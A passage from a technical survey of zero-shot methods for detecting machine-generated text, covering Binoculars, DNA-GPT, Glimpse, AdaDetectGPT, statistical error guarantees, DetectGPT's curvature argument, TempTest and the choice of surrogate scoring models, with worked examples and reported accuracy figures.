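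A low ratio indicates machine-generated text. Human texts average about 1, and the detector flags a passage that scores below 0.901. If one model were used in both roles, then of the two invented 100-token passages, the program's would score 0.87 and the person's would score 1.

The ratio adjusts for an unseen prompt because the prompt affects both of its parts. Once a passage has introduced an unusual subject, the models spread their probabilities over more continuations, so the expected surprise rises along with the observed surprise. The capybara passage had a log-perplexity of 2.20 and a Binoculars score of 0.73, which implies an expected value of about 3.0, so the text was predictable by that standard. The adjustment begins only after the subject appears in the text, so the first "capybara" is still a surprise.

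Division and subtraction correct for different kinds of variation. Suppose that text written from an ordinary prompt has an observed surprise of 1.6 per token and an expected surprise of 2.0. If a more unusual prompt doubles both figures, the ratio stays at 0.8 while the difference grows from 0.4 to 0.8. If it instead adds 1 to both, the difference stays at 0.4 while the ratio rises to 0.87. Hans and colleagues give an intuitive argument for using the ratio and otherwise rely on their experiments to support it.

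They use a second model to get a realistic estimate of how far another machine's choices would stray from the scoring model's. They expect a person's choices to stray further, provided that the two models resemble each other more than either resembles a person. Pairs of models with similar abilities worked best.

Binoculars drew attention for its low false-positive rate. In 2024 Hans and colleagues reported that it detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts in three collections (news, creative writing and student essays) while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human texts. Although it had no training on ChatGPT's writing, it outperformed GPTZero and Ghostbuster, two detectors tuned to ChatGPT's writing. With the fixed threshold of 0.901, it also caught 92% of GPT-3's answers and 90% of GPT-4's in a large collection of instructions and replies. Asking a Llama 2 chatbot to write like a pirate lowered recall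 by only one percentage point. In languages that Falcon models poorly, such as Urdu, false positives stayed rare but the detector missed much of the machine text.

These chatbots are now several generations old, and Kempton and colleagues found much the same comparison far weaker on GPT-5.4.

### Working through a commercial interface

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both need the complete probability distribution over the vocabulary, which companies seldom provide for their own models. *DNA-GPT* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by cutting a passage in the middle, giving the first half to the suspected model and having it write new second halves. If the original ending shares many word sequences with the new ones, the model probably wrote the passage. This version requires no probabilities. A second version, for models that provide them, compares the probabilities of the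 original and new endings.

Yang and colleagues reported that the method outperformed OpenAI's trained classifier on four English datasets and one German one, but it did less well in later comparisons. When Bao and colleagues generated ten endings for each passage, it had an average AUROC of 0.851 on the five base models, slightly below raw likelihood at 0.868. Dubois and colleagues found that it performed poorly except on text sampled with a low temperature or a small top-p value. At higher settings, a model seldom words an ending the same way twice, so even its own text may share few phrases with the new endings.

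Some commercial interfaces return the probability of each token in a submitted text, along with those of the few most likely alternatives. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Glimpse*, estimate the rest of the distribution from these. This is easier than it sounds, because $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ depend only on the list of probabilities and not on which token has which. In the simplest version, the probabilities beyond the top $K$ shrink by a constant factor $\lambda$ from one rank to the next,

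$$p(k)=p(K)\,\lambda^{k-K}\quad\text{for } k>K$$

with $\lambda$ chosen so that all the probabilities add up to one. Two other versions use a curve based on Zipf's law of word frequencies and a small neural network.

The paper's example is the word after "President", where the top three tokens, "Joe", "Biden" and "Donald", have probabilities of 0.37, 0.24 and 0.11. That leaves 0.28 for the unseen tokens. Spreading it geometrically requires $\lambda\approx0.72$, which gives the fourth token 0.08, the fifth 0.06 and so on. The expected log-probability is then about −1.90, so "Joe", at −0.99, has a surplus of 0.91. Without the unseen tokens, the expected value would be −0.95 and "Joe" would have a deficit of 0.04. In the experiments, giving the unseen tokens zero probability lowered average AUROC from 0.963 to 0.931.

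With GPT-3.5 as the scoring model, Glimpse raised Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC on text from five chatbots to about 0.95, compared with 0.91 for a pair of small open models. It was also about four times as fast as DNA-GPT, which generates ten new endings per passage. The geometric version usually matched the true distribution least well but detected machine text at least as accurately as the others, so a faithful reconstruction does not seem essential. The main constraint is access, because Glimpse needs probabilities for the text under test and many chat interfaces report them only for text the model writes.

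### Improving the comparison with training data

Centring cannot reveal every difference between a model and a person. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaDetectGPT*, demonstrate this with an imaginary language of two words, "yes" and "no". If the model says "yes" with probability $a$ and people say it with average probability $b$, the average score per word of machine text minus that of human text is

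$$(a-b)\log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

With $a=0.55$ and $b=0.9$, the two averages differ by only 0.07, although people say "yes" far more often than the model does. As $a$ approaches one half, the difference approaches zero, however often people say "yes".

AdaDetectGPT passes every log-probability through a function $w$ before subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread. In the two-word language, a suitable $w$ restores the full difference of 0.35. For real text, the method learns $w$ from human writing by finding the smooth curve that best separates the words people chose from the words the model predicted. Learning $w$ takes less than a minute because it only requires solving a set of linear equations.

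The curve helped modestly when the source model did the scoring. Averaged over the same five base models, AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.84 on news, from 0.86 to 0.89 on Wikipedia text and from 0.89 to 0.92 on stories. The paper reports gains of up to 37%, but it measures them as shares of the remaining distance to a perfect score. On text from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which a surrogate model had to score, AUROC rose by an average of 0.002 and 0.004 respectively.

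Fu and colleagues train the scoring model itself on pairs of human and machine texts, pushing its centred score towards zero for the human text and towards a chosen positive value for the machine text. Earlier training methods also tried to keep the model close to its original predictions. Fu and colleagues drop that requirement, arguing that a detector doesn't need to remain a good language model. Their detector had an average AUROC of 0.935 on one part of a new collection with text from 17 models, much higher than Fast-DetectGPT and other earlier methods.

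### Guarantees on the error rates

A teacher can use centred scores to calculate how often a particular threshold will be wrong, at least for machine text. A high AUROC does not give this error rate. If the scoring model drew every token itself, the surplus at each position averages zero, whatever came before. A running total of such terms is called a martingale, and a version of the central limit theorem applies to it even though each token depends on the earlier ones. For long texts, $z$ therefore follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

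Zhou and colleagues use this result to set a threshold without any machine examples. To miss no more than 5% of the model's texts, a detector flags everything above −1.645, the point below which 5% of the bell curve lies. For a target $\alpha$ and a text of $L$ tokens, they prove that the expected share of missed machine texts is at most

$$\alpha+O\!\left(\frac{\log L}{\sqrt{L}}\right)+O\!\left(\mathbb{E}\,|V_L-1|^{1/3}\right)$$

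where $V_L$ compares the variance calculated along one passage with the variance over all the model's passages. Both extra terms shrink as texts get longer, if $V_L$ settles at 1. The proof leaves their constants unspecified, and at 200 tokens $\log L/\sqrt{L}$ is still 0.37, so the formula gives no usable number for a short essay. In tests on three collections and two models, however, the miss rate stayed close to its target.

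A threshold below zero is surprising given the measurements of Bao and colleagues, in which human news articles scored around 0 and machine ones around 3. The sampling method explains the machine score. In the Walden Pond example with four invented continuations, top-k sampling with $k=2$ gains an average of 0.26 over the expected log-probability. Over 100 such positions, text sampled this way would score about 4.3 on average, while untruncated samples would average 0. An average near 3 therefore suggests that the text was truncated during sampling, probably because of the software default that Kempton and colleagues identified. The same default would help to explain why Fast-DetectGPT did much better in the original tests than in those of Zhou and colleagues, where it averaged 0.80 to 0.89 on the three kinds of text. The later tests were also harder because each machine text continued 120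 tokens of human writing instead of 30.

The guarantee limits how often the detector misses machine text, but a wrongly accused student needs a limit on false positives. Zhou and colleagues prove only that the false-positive rate approaches that of the best available curve $w$, and that rate could itself be high. The guarantee doesn't extend to false positives because the model's probabilities describe only how the model writes.

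Radvand and colleagues prove the strongest result, which limits both the chance of falsely attributing a single passage to a model and the chance of missing one the model wrote. Their test for whether a known model wrote a text compares the text's log-perplexity with the model's average entropy along the passage. If the model wrote the text, the two values converge as the text gets longer. If another source wrote it, the log-perplexity settles near a different value, the cross-entropy between that source and the model. Under the theorem's conditions, both error rates fall exponentially with length. They also show that for some pairs of sources, no test can make both error rates fall faster than that.

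The earlier example of a choice between two words shows how quickly errors become rarer as texts get longer. When the model picks the more common word 80% of the time and people pick it 90% of the time, the expected log-perplexities are 0.50 and 0.36, so a natural rule attributes a text to the model if its value is within 0.07 of 0.50. By the bell-curve approximation, at 100 words this rule wrongly attributes about 5% of human texts to the model and misses about 21% of the model's own texts. At 400 words the rates are about 0.04% and 1.2%.

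The theorem requires that the other source differ from the model by some minimum amount. A model that gave each of the two words a probability of one half would fail this condition, and the rule would attribute all human writing to that model, however long the passage. Nobody can check in advance that a particular student's writing differs enough from the model's.

Both proofs also assume that the tester knows the probabilities from which the model drew its tokens, which depend on the prompt and the sampling settings. If the tester doesn't have the prompt, machine text can fall well below its expected likelihood and escape detection. Truncated sampling raises the score, which does not harm the one-sided rule of Zhou and colleagues but could defeat a test that looks for a difference near zero, unless the tester applies the same truncation.

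*A Distribution-Free Framework for Rewrite-Based Human-text Detection via Knockoff Filtering* (Liu, 2026) gives a guarantee for rewrite-based methods that applies to many texts at once. If a machine text and its rewrite are statistically interchangeable, the guarantee limits the share of machine texts among those accepted as human. Under DetectGPT's hypothesis, a machine text should score higher than its rewrites, so the two are not interchangeable. The guarantee therefore suits methods whose rewrites are as typical of machine writing as the original.

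Limiting the rate of false accusations requires a sample of human writing. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) sets the limit with conformal prediction, which ranks a new passage's score among those of known human texts. With 999 such texts and a limit of 1%, the basic method flags a passage only if its score is among the ten highest of the 1,000. If a person wrote the passage and it comes from the same population as the others, every place in the ranking is equally likely, so the chance of a false flag is at most 1%. This works with any score, and the paper applies a refined version to seven detectors. As Radvand and colleagues point out, the method does not limit the number of machine texts that the detector misses. Its limit on false flags also may not hold for a different kind of writing, so a threshold set on newspaper articles does not guarantee the same limit for first-year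 students' work.

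## What the comparison measures

Rewriting a machine text usually lowers its likelihood by more than rewriting a human text does. Mitchell and colleagues interpret this as evidence that machine text sits near a local peak of the model's probability function. The pattern is well established, but their derivation relies on conditions that text and T5's edits don't meet. The same pattern would appear if a model gave certain phrasings higher probability, or if low-temperature or truncated sampling produced the text. For base models, much of the evidence supports the sampling explanation.

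### The curvature derivation

A function of one variable curves downwards at a peak, so its second derivative there is negative. For a function $f$ of many variables, the Hessian matrix $A$ contains all the second derivatives. Its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, adds up the curvature along every axis. A strongly negative trace means $f$ falls away from the point in most directions.

Mitchell and colleagues take $f$ to be the log-probability and treat the passage $x$ as a point in a continuous space. They begin with Hutchinson's trace estimator, which uses a random vector $z$ whose components are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1:

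$$\mathrm{tr}(A)=\mathbb{E}\left[z^\top A z\right]$$

This holds because the product of two different components averages to zero, while the square of each component averages to one. They then approximate $z^\top A z$ by finite differences, which compare the value of $f$ at $x$ with its values a step $h$ away on either side:

$$z^\top A z\approx\frac{f(x+hz)+f(x-hz)-2f(x)}{h^2}$$

With $h=1$, the two equations together give

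$$-\mathrm{tr}(A)\approx 2f(x)-\mathbb{E}\left[f(x+z)+f(x-z)\right]$$

If $z$ and $-z$ are equally likely, then $f(x+z)$ and $f(x-z)$ have the same average, so

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(A)\approx f(x)-\mathbb{E}\left[f(x+z)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the perturbation discrepancy, with random steps in place of rewrites. Take $f(x_1,x_2)=-\tfrac12(3x_1^2+x_2^2)$, which peaks at the origin. Its second derivatives in $x_1$ and $x_2$ are −3 and −1, so the trace is −4. If each component of $z$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, every step from the origin lowers $f$ by 2, half the absolute value of the trace.

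Mitchell and colleagues write that machine text has "negative curvature", the usual sign for a peak. Bao and colleagues call the same pattern "positive curvature" because their score is positive when a passage is more probable than its alternatives.

### Where text departs from the derivation

Text is discrete, so log-probability has no derivatives with respect to it. Mitchell and colleagues address this by assuming a "latent semantic space" in which passages with similar meanings lie close together. They treat each T5 edit as a random step in this space, with the new point then converted back into words. They don't construct the space or show that T5's edits amount to independent steps of equal variance in every direction.

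The edits are also large. Finite differences need steps small enough for $f$ to behave like a parabola, but a rewrite removes about 30 words from a passage of 200. In the invented example of passage A, rewriting lowered the log-likelihood by an average of 18, which makes a typical rewrite about 66 million times less probable than the original.

The most serious problem is that T5's edits aren't symmetric. If steps lean in one direction, the slope of $f$ affects the result as well as its curvature. With $g$ for the gradient,

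$$f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(x+z)]\approx -g\cdot\mathbb{E}[z]-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[z^\top A z\right]$$

The function $f(x)=2x$ has a slope but no curvature. If equal numbers of steps from a point are +1 and −1, the average value of $f$ after the steps is the same as at the starting point, but if three quarters of the steps are −1, the average is 1 lower. T5's edits tend towards words to which T5 assigns high probability, so they could lower the likelihood of another model's text even if that text is not at a likelihood peak.

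A calculation with a single gap shows how much depends on the rewriter. Let $c$ be the text on both sides of the gap, and let $p(w\mid c)$ be the probability that the source model's distribution implies for the words $w$ in it. If T5 draws its replacements from $q$, the expected discrepancy is

$$\log p(w\mid c)-\sum_u q(u\mid c)\log p(u\mid c)$$

When the source model writes the passage by plain sampling, $w$ is a random draw from $p(\cdot\mid c)$. A rewriter that matched the source model exactly would replace $w$ with another draw from the same distribution, so the average discrepancy would be zero, whatever the shape of the probability function. An average drop in plain samples therefore comes from the mismatch between T5 and the source model.

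The discrepancy can still differ between human and machine text. Let $h(w\mid c)$ be the probability that a person would have written $w$ in the same gap. The average discrepancy of machine text then exceeds that of human text by

$$\sum_w \left(p(w\mid c)-h(w\mid c)\right)\log p(w\mid c)$$

T5's choices cancel out, leaving a local version of $L-H$, the amount by which the model's own words are more probable than a person's.

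Sampled text also does not sit at a peak in the strict sense, where every small change would make it less probable. In the Walden Pond example, plain sampling picks a less probable word than "blue" half the time. A passage with 100 such choices almost certainly contains many words that have a more probable alternative. Sampled text can therefore be more probable than its average rewrite but less probable than some of its rewrites. Later papers nevertheless repeat the stronger claim as settled. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) describes machine text as forming a "sharp peak", and *Luminol-AIDetect* places it near local maxima.

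Fast-DetectGPT draws a new token at every position, so the alternatives it compares with a passage are not close variants of it. If each position had four equally likely options, an alternative would match the passage at only about a quarter of the positions. The method still outperforms DetectGPT, so closeness to the original does not seem essential.

### What different rewrites show

The main experimental support for the curvature interpretation comes from changing the model that fills the gaps. On 200 Wikipedia paragraphs, Mitchell and colleagues found that larger versions of T5 improved detection for source models of various sizes. Filling the gaps with random words from the vocabulary worked poorly, though some difference between human and machine text remained. They argue that a larger T5 represents the semantic space better, so its random steps correspond to meaningful changes. They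 also suspect that poor rewrites explain DetectGPT's lower accuracy on biomedical answers.

These results don't require a semantic space. Suppose that a machine used top-k sampling with $k=2$ to write the Walden Pond continuations, while a person's choices matched the model's probabilities. The machine's words would have an average log-probability of −0.88, and the person's −1.14. A rewriter that also matched the model would average −1.14, so the machine text would drop by 0.26 per changed word and the human text would not drop on average. A poor rewriter makes every text much less probable, and variation between passages then hides this difference. For example, random words might average −15, which gives drops of 14.12 and 13.86. The difference is still 0.26, but a 5% variation in the size of the drop between passages would be about 0.7.

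Bao and colleagues damaged the passages instead of the rewrites, swapping two neighbouring words in every sentence of more than 20 words in ChatGPT's texts. With GPT-Neo-2.7B as the scoring model, DetectGPT's average AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.51, while Fast-DetectGPT's fell from 0.96 to 0.86 and raw likelihood's from 0.94 to 0.81. DetectGPT probably lost the most because T5 can repair a swapped pair, which makes the rewrite more probable than the passage. Its score therefore depends on whether nearby wordings are more probable, but every explanation considered here predicts that.

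*Luminol-AIDetect* tests whether rewrites need to preserve meaning. It shuffles the sentences within each paragraph, or the words if the text has only one sentence, and uses GPT-Neo-2.7B to compute the perplexity before and after. Shuffling generally raised the perplexity of machine text more than that of human text. To classify a text, the detector calculates the sum, difference, ratio, log-ratio and percentage change of the two perplexities. It compares each with curves fitted to known human and machine texts from the same genre, then takes a majority vote.

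On RAID's eight genres, the method wrongly flagged an average of 0.1% of human texts and missed 3.1% of machine texts. Binoculars wrongly flagged 0.5% and missed 1.7%, while Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged 1.7% and missed 4.4%. Shuffling destroys the order of an argument without adding words, so a useful comparison text doesn't have to keep the original's meaning or contain new words. But shuffling changes a text much less than random replacement does, because most sentences stay intact and lose only the context before them. A model can use the preceding text when it chooses each word, so its sentences may depend on that text in ways that can be measured with another model.

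The error rates are weaker evidence for this explanation than they appear. The sum of the two perplexities partly reflects how predictable the text was to begin with, and the fitted curves use labelled examples from each genre. The detector also missed only 0.6% of machine texts in which look-alike characters had replaced ordinary letters, a lower rate than for unaltered ones. The substituted characters may push the perplexities into the range the detector classifies as machine-written. RAID altered only machine texts, so the experiment can't show whether the same characters would make the detector flag human writing.

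### Word choice and unintended watermarks

Bao and colleagues explain the signal by word choice, without relying on rewriting. They argue that a model favours probable words more than an individual writer does. They leave the theory to future work and do not explain why a model's choices should be more probable than its own distribution predicts, which is not the case under plain sampling.

In a second interpretation of their results, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a model watermarks its own text by accident if it imitates people imperfectly. A watermark is a bias that a developer deliberately adds to a model's word choices so that a detector can later recognise the model's text. If rewrites with the same meaning are consistently less probable than the original, the model has a bias towards one phrasing that a person would consider "roughly arbitrary".

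This account predicts that the signal weakens as models imitate people better, and that detection works best when the source model scores the text. The DetectGPT experiments agree with both predictions but don't rule out the other accounts, because larger models were harder to detect on every measure except entropy, and any method that relies on the source model's probabilities should lose accuracy when it uses another model's.

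Another possibility is that detectors respond to how typical a text is, whoever wrote it. In *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026), editing human text to make it more typical raised its machine score, while editing articles that were already clean had almost no effect. Typicality mattered between 2.6 and 8.6 times as much as formality, depending on the detector. The paper also compared formal with informal human writing. Formal writing scored as more machine-like 68% of the time with raw likelihood and 91% with log-rank, but 45% with Binoculars and 33% with Fast-DetectGPT, where 50% means no preference. Comparing a text with the model's expectations thus removed the bias against formal writers, but Fast-DetectGPT was biased against informal writers instead.

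### Traces of temperature and truncation

Kempton, Burrell and Cheverall (2025), in *TempTest*, look for the signal in the way programs adjust probabilities when they generate text. At temperature $\tau$, the program divides each adjusted probability by a total, $Z_i$:

$$q_\tau(v\mid x_{<i})=\frac{p(v\mid x_{<i})^{1/\tau}}{Z_i},\qquad Z_i=\sum_v p(v\mid x_{<i})^{1/\tau}$$

The total $Z_i$ varies by position. It is close to 1 when one token is nearly certain and much smaller when many are possible. Dividing by a small $Z_i$ raises the probabilities, so this procedure favours texts that pass through open-ended contexts more than a single adjustment over whole texts would.

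Suppose a text starts with "The" or "A", each with probability 0.5. Only one word can follow "The", while two equally likely words can follow "A". The three possible texts have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A temperature of 0.5 squares probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Applying this once to the whole texts gives 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. Applying it at each word leaves the probabilities at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the texts that begin with "A" have a combined probability of one half instead of one third. *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies* (Kempton and Burrell, 2025) develops the theory of this effect.

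The TempTest score compares a text's probability under plain sampling with its probability at temperature $\tau$:

$$T(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log Z_i-\left(\frac1\tau-1\right)\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(x_i\mid x_{<i})}{q_\tau(x_i\mid x_{<i})}$$

If a fair coin decided which of the two sampling methods to use, then by Bayes' rule temperature sampling would be the more probable source whenever $T(x)$ is below zero. In the Walden Pond example with $\tau=0.5$, "blue" scores −0.31 and "green" scores +0.89. The average score is +0.13 under plain sampling and −0.10 at the lower temperature.

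Kempton and colleagues say they have no theory of why human text should resemble plain samples, but the formula suggests one. The average of $T(x)$ over human text is how much sharpening the model's probabilities to temperature $\tau$ would raise its log loss. Training a base model minimises its log loss on human text, so sharpening should make its predictions worse and human text should score above zero on average, at least when it resembles the training data. This need not hold for instruction-tuned models, whose further training tends to make them overconfident.

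The comparison between TempTest and other detectors used passages of only 50 tokens, which five models had generated at a temperature of 0.8. When the source model computed the scores, the average AUROC was 0.945 for TempTest, 0.936 for Fast-DetectGPT, 0.81 for raw likelihood and 0.70 for DetectGPT. TempTest's advantage was clearest on the newest model, Llama 3.1, where its AUROC on news was 0.85, compared with 0.79 for Fast-DetectGPT.

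This doesn't favour the temperature explanation over word choice, because the two scores are nearly the same. When $\tau$ is close to 1, $\log Z_i$ is approximately $-(1/\tau-1)H_i$, where $H_i$ is the entropy, and so

$$T(x)\approx-\left(\frac1\tau-1\right)\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})+H_i\right]$$

Apart from a negative constant, this is the numerator of Fast-DetectGPT's score divided by the number of tokens. The results follow the same pattern. With Llama 3.1 scoring text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, TempTest's average AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.68 as its temperature setting rose from 0.6 to 0.9, towards Fast-DetectGPT's 0.65. (At exactly 1, every text scores zero and the AUROC is 0.5, which tells nothing about plain samples.)

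A separate experiment with top-k sampling gives more direct evidence of a trace. Kempton and colleagues found that 61 of 500 human stories contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the model's top 50. They had Llama 3.1 write replacements for these stretches with $k=50$, so that neither the human nor the machine passages contained a token outside the top 50. They then compared the passages by the total probability of the top 50 tokens at each position. Top-k sampling always stays within the top 50, but people tend to do so for that long only where those tokens cover nearly all the probability. Using a low average total as the sign of machine text gave an AUROC of 0.70.

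Top-p sampling should leave almost no trace of this kind, because the tokens it keeps always have a total probability of about $p$. Kempton and colleagues could not produce comparable results for it. Yet Dubois and colleagues detected text generated with top-p at 0.9 with AUROCs of 0.89 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.97 for Binoculars. Detection therefore depends on the removal of improbable words as well as on rescaling.

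### How to separate the explanations

An experiment could separate these causes by having one base model continue the same human openings with plain sampling, with ordinary top-k or temperature sampling, and with a version that applies the same preference for likely words but rescales only once, over whole texts. The same model would then score the continuations with the opening visible. The table shows where each cause, acting alone, should leave a detectable signal.

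| Cause | Plain sampling | Rescaling at each word | Rescaling over whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in the model's probabilities | yes | yes | yes |
| Removal of unlikely words | no | yes | yes |
| Distortion from rescaling at each word | no | yes | no |

Rescaling probabilities over whole texts is difficult because there are too many possible texts to list, but *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* proposes an approximate method and applies it to the Pythia models. In most settings, this method performed worse than ordinary decoding, so an experiment using it would need to check that the detector wasn't just responding to poorer text.

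The closest evidence comes from Dubois and colleagues, who changed only the sampling settings of Llama-3.2-3B. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.95 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.87 at 0.9 and 0.37 at 1.1. It also fell from 0.92 to 0.76 as the top-$k$ cutoff rose from 10 to 1,000. The signal weakened as sampling came closer to the model's full distribution, which suggests that temperature and truncation produced much of the signal. But the detector was run without the prompts and with an instruction-tuned companion model, and both could have shifted the scores.

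Zhou and colleagues' tests of AdaDetectGPT suggest that decoding is only part of the explanation. Their miss rates matched the theory for plain samples, yet Fast-DetectGPT still did much better than guessing in their comparisons on base models. If those texts were also plain samples, human writing must have scored below zero, which means the models were too confident about what people would write.

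## When the generating model is unknown

DetectGPT achieved its best results when the model that wrote the text also scored it. A teacher rarely knows which chatbot a student may have used, so a surrogate model has to score the text. Rewriting the passage helps much less with a surrogate. On text that ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote in 2023, a plain likelihood threshold clearly beat DetectGPT. In tests on newer chatbots, the two methods have performed about equally, mainly because the threshold now works much less well.

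### Scoring with another model

Mitchell and colleagues tested surrogate scoring models in their 2023 DetectGPT paper. GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B and GPT-J each scored text from all three models, with 200 samples drawn from news, Wikipedia and stories. DetectGPT worked best when a model scored its own text. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-2.7B were better scorers on average than GPT-J, the largest of the three.

Later that year, Bao and colleagues used GPT-Neo-2.7B to score text from the five original base models. DetectGPT's average AUROC fell from 0.955 to 0.874. This average understates the loss because one of the five models was GPT-Neo-2.7B itself, for which the results did not change. Over the other four, DetectGPT's average fell from 0.949 to 0.847, while Fast-DetectGPT's fell only from 0.987 to 0.960. The losses were largest on Wikipedia text, where DetectGPT's AUROC for GPT-2 fell from 0.99 to 0.74.

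Text from four other source models (BLOOM, OPT-13B and two versions of Llama) was even harder to detect. DetectGPT averaged 0.84 on them with the source model's probabilities and 0.72 with the surrogate's. Bao and colleagues suspect that GPT-Neo-2.7B was trained on text too different from the source models' training data.

A small calculation shows what a surrogate can miss. Suppose that "big" and "large" would fit a gap equally well. The source model writes "big" 70% of the time, and people write it half the time. With $p$ for the source model, $h$ for people and now $s$ for the scoring model, the earlier formula for the gap between machine and human discrepancies becomes

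$$\sum_w \left(p(w)-h(w)\right)\log s(w)$$

When the source model does the scoring, $s=p$ and the difference is 0.17. If a surrogate gives the two words equal probability, the difference is zero. If it gives "large" a probability of 70% and the other word 30%, the difference is −0.17, which counts as evidence for a human writer. A surrogate can therefore detect a pattern that language models share, such as favoring common words over rare ones, but not one specific to the source model.

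The same expression describes how a surrogate affects raw likelihood at a single position. But detection by raw likelihood also benefits when a whole passage is unusually predictable, whereas DetectGPT's subtraction largely removes that predictability from its score.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023

The Fast-DetectGPT paper reports the strongest result in favor of the threshold. Bao and colleagues had ChatGPT and GPT-4 each write 150 news articles, 150 stories and 150 answers to biomedical questions at a temperature of 0.8. They told the chatbots to act as professional news, fiction or technical writers and gave them either the first 30 tokens of a human text or the biomedical question. GPT-Neo-2.7B scored all the texts, and DetectGPT used the largest T5 model (11 billion parameters) for its rewrites.

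The table adds results for GPT-3, a base model. The first row gives the figures from the original DetectGPT paper, in which GPT-3 scored its own text. All figures are AUROCs averaged over the three kinds of text.

| Machine text | Scoring model | Average log-likelihood | DetectGPT | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | GPT-3 | 0.76 | 0.85 | not tested |
| GPT-3 | GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.749 | 0.775 | 0.870 |
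| ChatGPT | GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.936 | 0.822 | 0.962 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.821 | 0.623 | 0.906 |

The raw likelihood threshold beat DetectGPT on all three kinds of text from both chatbots. On GPT-4's news articles, it reached an AUROC of 0.80, while DetectGPT scored 0.57, close to chance. With 150 texts of each kind, the sampling error for an AUROC near 0.8 is typically about 0.025, which is too small to explain gaps of this size.

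The rows for GPT-3 help to separate two causes. Replacing GPT-3's own probabilities with a surrogate's cost DetectGPT about 0.075 and raw likelihood only about 0.01, which removed most of DetectGPT's lead. But it did not put the threshold ahead. That happened only with the chatbots: from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, raw likelihood gained 0.19 and DetectGPT 0.05. (Bao and colleagues describe the GPT-3 results as following the same trend as the chatbot results, but in their own table DetectGPT still has a slight lead on GPT-3.)

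They do not directly explain the reversal. They do suggest that Fast-DetectGPT did better on ChatGPT than on GPT-3 because instruction tuning and training on human feedback make chatbots favor probable tokens. This would also raise raw likelihood.

The rest of the explanation is inference. Temperature probably contributed, since raw likelihood had already slightly outperformed DetectGPT at temperature 0.8 when base models scored their own text. The test's design also favoured the likelihood threshold. Human and machine texts shared their openings or questions, so a difference in overall predictability was more likely to reflect who wrote them than what they were about, and DetectGPT subtracts much of that difference.

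Subtracting a baseline can't be the whole problem, though, because Fast-DetectGPT also subtracts one and beat the threshold on both chatbots. The T5 rewrites are a likelier weakness. Chatbot text was so predictable that low entropy was a fair sign of machine writing, with an AUROC of 0.73 for ChatGPT. In such text, T5 may often put back the original word or one just as probable, in which case the likelihood drops little or not at all. Fast-DetectGPT computes its expected value from the whole distribution, so it doesn't depend on T5's output.

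### Are smaller surrogates better?

Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues ran a much larger version of the nine-way test in *Smaller Language Models are Better Zero-shot Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2024, first circulated in 2023). They used 23 models, with 70 million to 6.7 billion parameters, to score text from 16 generators, including GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The generators continued the first 20 tokens of Wikipedia paragraphs and stories, and each pool held 300 human and 300 machine texts.

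With DetectGPT's score, the small models did best. OPT-125M had an average AUROC of 0.92 over all the generators, compared with 0.54 for OPT-6.7B and 0.47 for GPT-J. The model family and its training data made less difference than size. These are the results for the four OPT models, with the rewrite score first in each cell and raw likelihood second:

| Scoring model | GPT-4 text | ChatGPT text | All 16 generators |
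|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.90 / 0.94 | 0.86 / 0.94 | 0.92 / 0.91 |
| OPT-350M | 0.89 / 0.95 | 0.84 / 0.94 | 0.90 / 0.88 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.84 / 0.95 | 0.80 / 0.95 | 0.76 / 0.75 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.71 / 0.94 | 0.67 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.61 |

Mireshghallah and colleagues explain the pattern by the kinds of text to which a model assigns high likelihood. In their measurements, a model gave high likelihood to text from generators of its own size or larger, but not to text from smaller ones. A large model also fits human writing more closely and gives it a higher likelihood, which narrows the gap between human and machine text. A small model gives human text a much lower likelihood than almost any machine text.

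They found a similar effect within single models by testing copies saved during training. The finished model was consistently the worst detector. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.75 on ChatGPT text after 1,000 training steps and 0.52 after 143,000. They hypothesize that a partly trained model has a smoother probability function, so it scores other models' text much like its own. This is useful for detecting text from any model rather than a particular one.

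The advice to use a small surrogate applies less widely than the title suggests. Most of the 16 generators were small open models, and large scoring models did worst on text from those generators. OPT-6.7B, for example, had an AUROC of 0.33 on text from OPT-125M. On text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, the surrogate's size greatly affected the AUROC of the rewrite score but barely affected that of raw likelihood, which stayed at 0.94 or 0.95. The likelihood threshold beat the rewrite score with all four surrogates, though by only 0.04 on GPT-4 text with the smallest. This confirms, with different texts and scoring models, the reversal that Bao and colleagues found.

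Other tests have found no simple relationship between a surrogate's size and how well it works. Bao and colleagues found that GPT-Neo-2.7B made a better surrogate than either the smaller GPT-2 or the larger GPT-J. In *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, Chen and Khisti (2025) report that most of the detectors they compared improved with stronger scoring models, especially on stories by GPT-5-Chat. A small surrogate may be enough when the generator is small or very predictable, but newer chatbots seem to require a stronger one.

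### Topic and the number of rewrites

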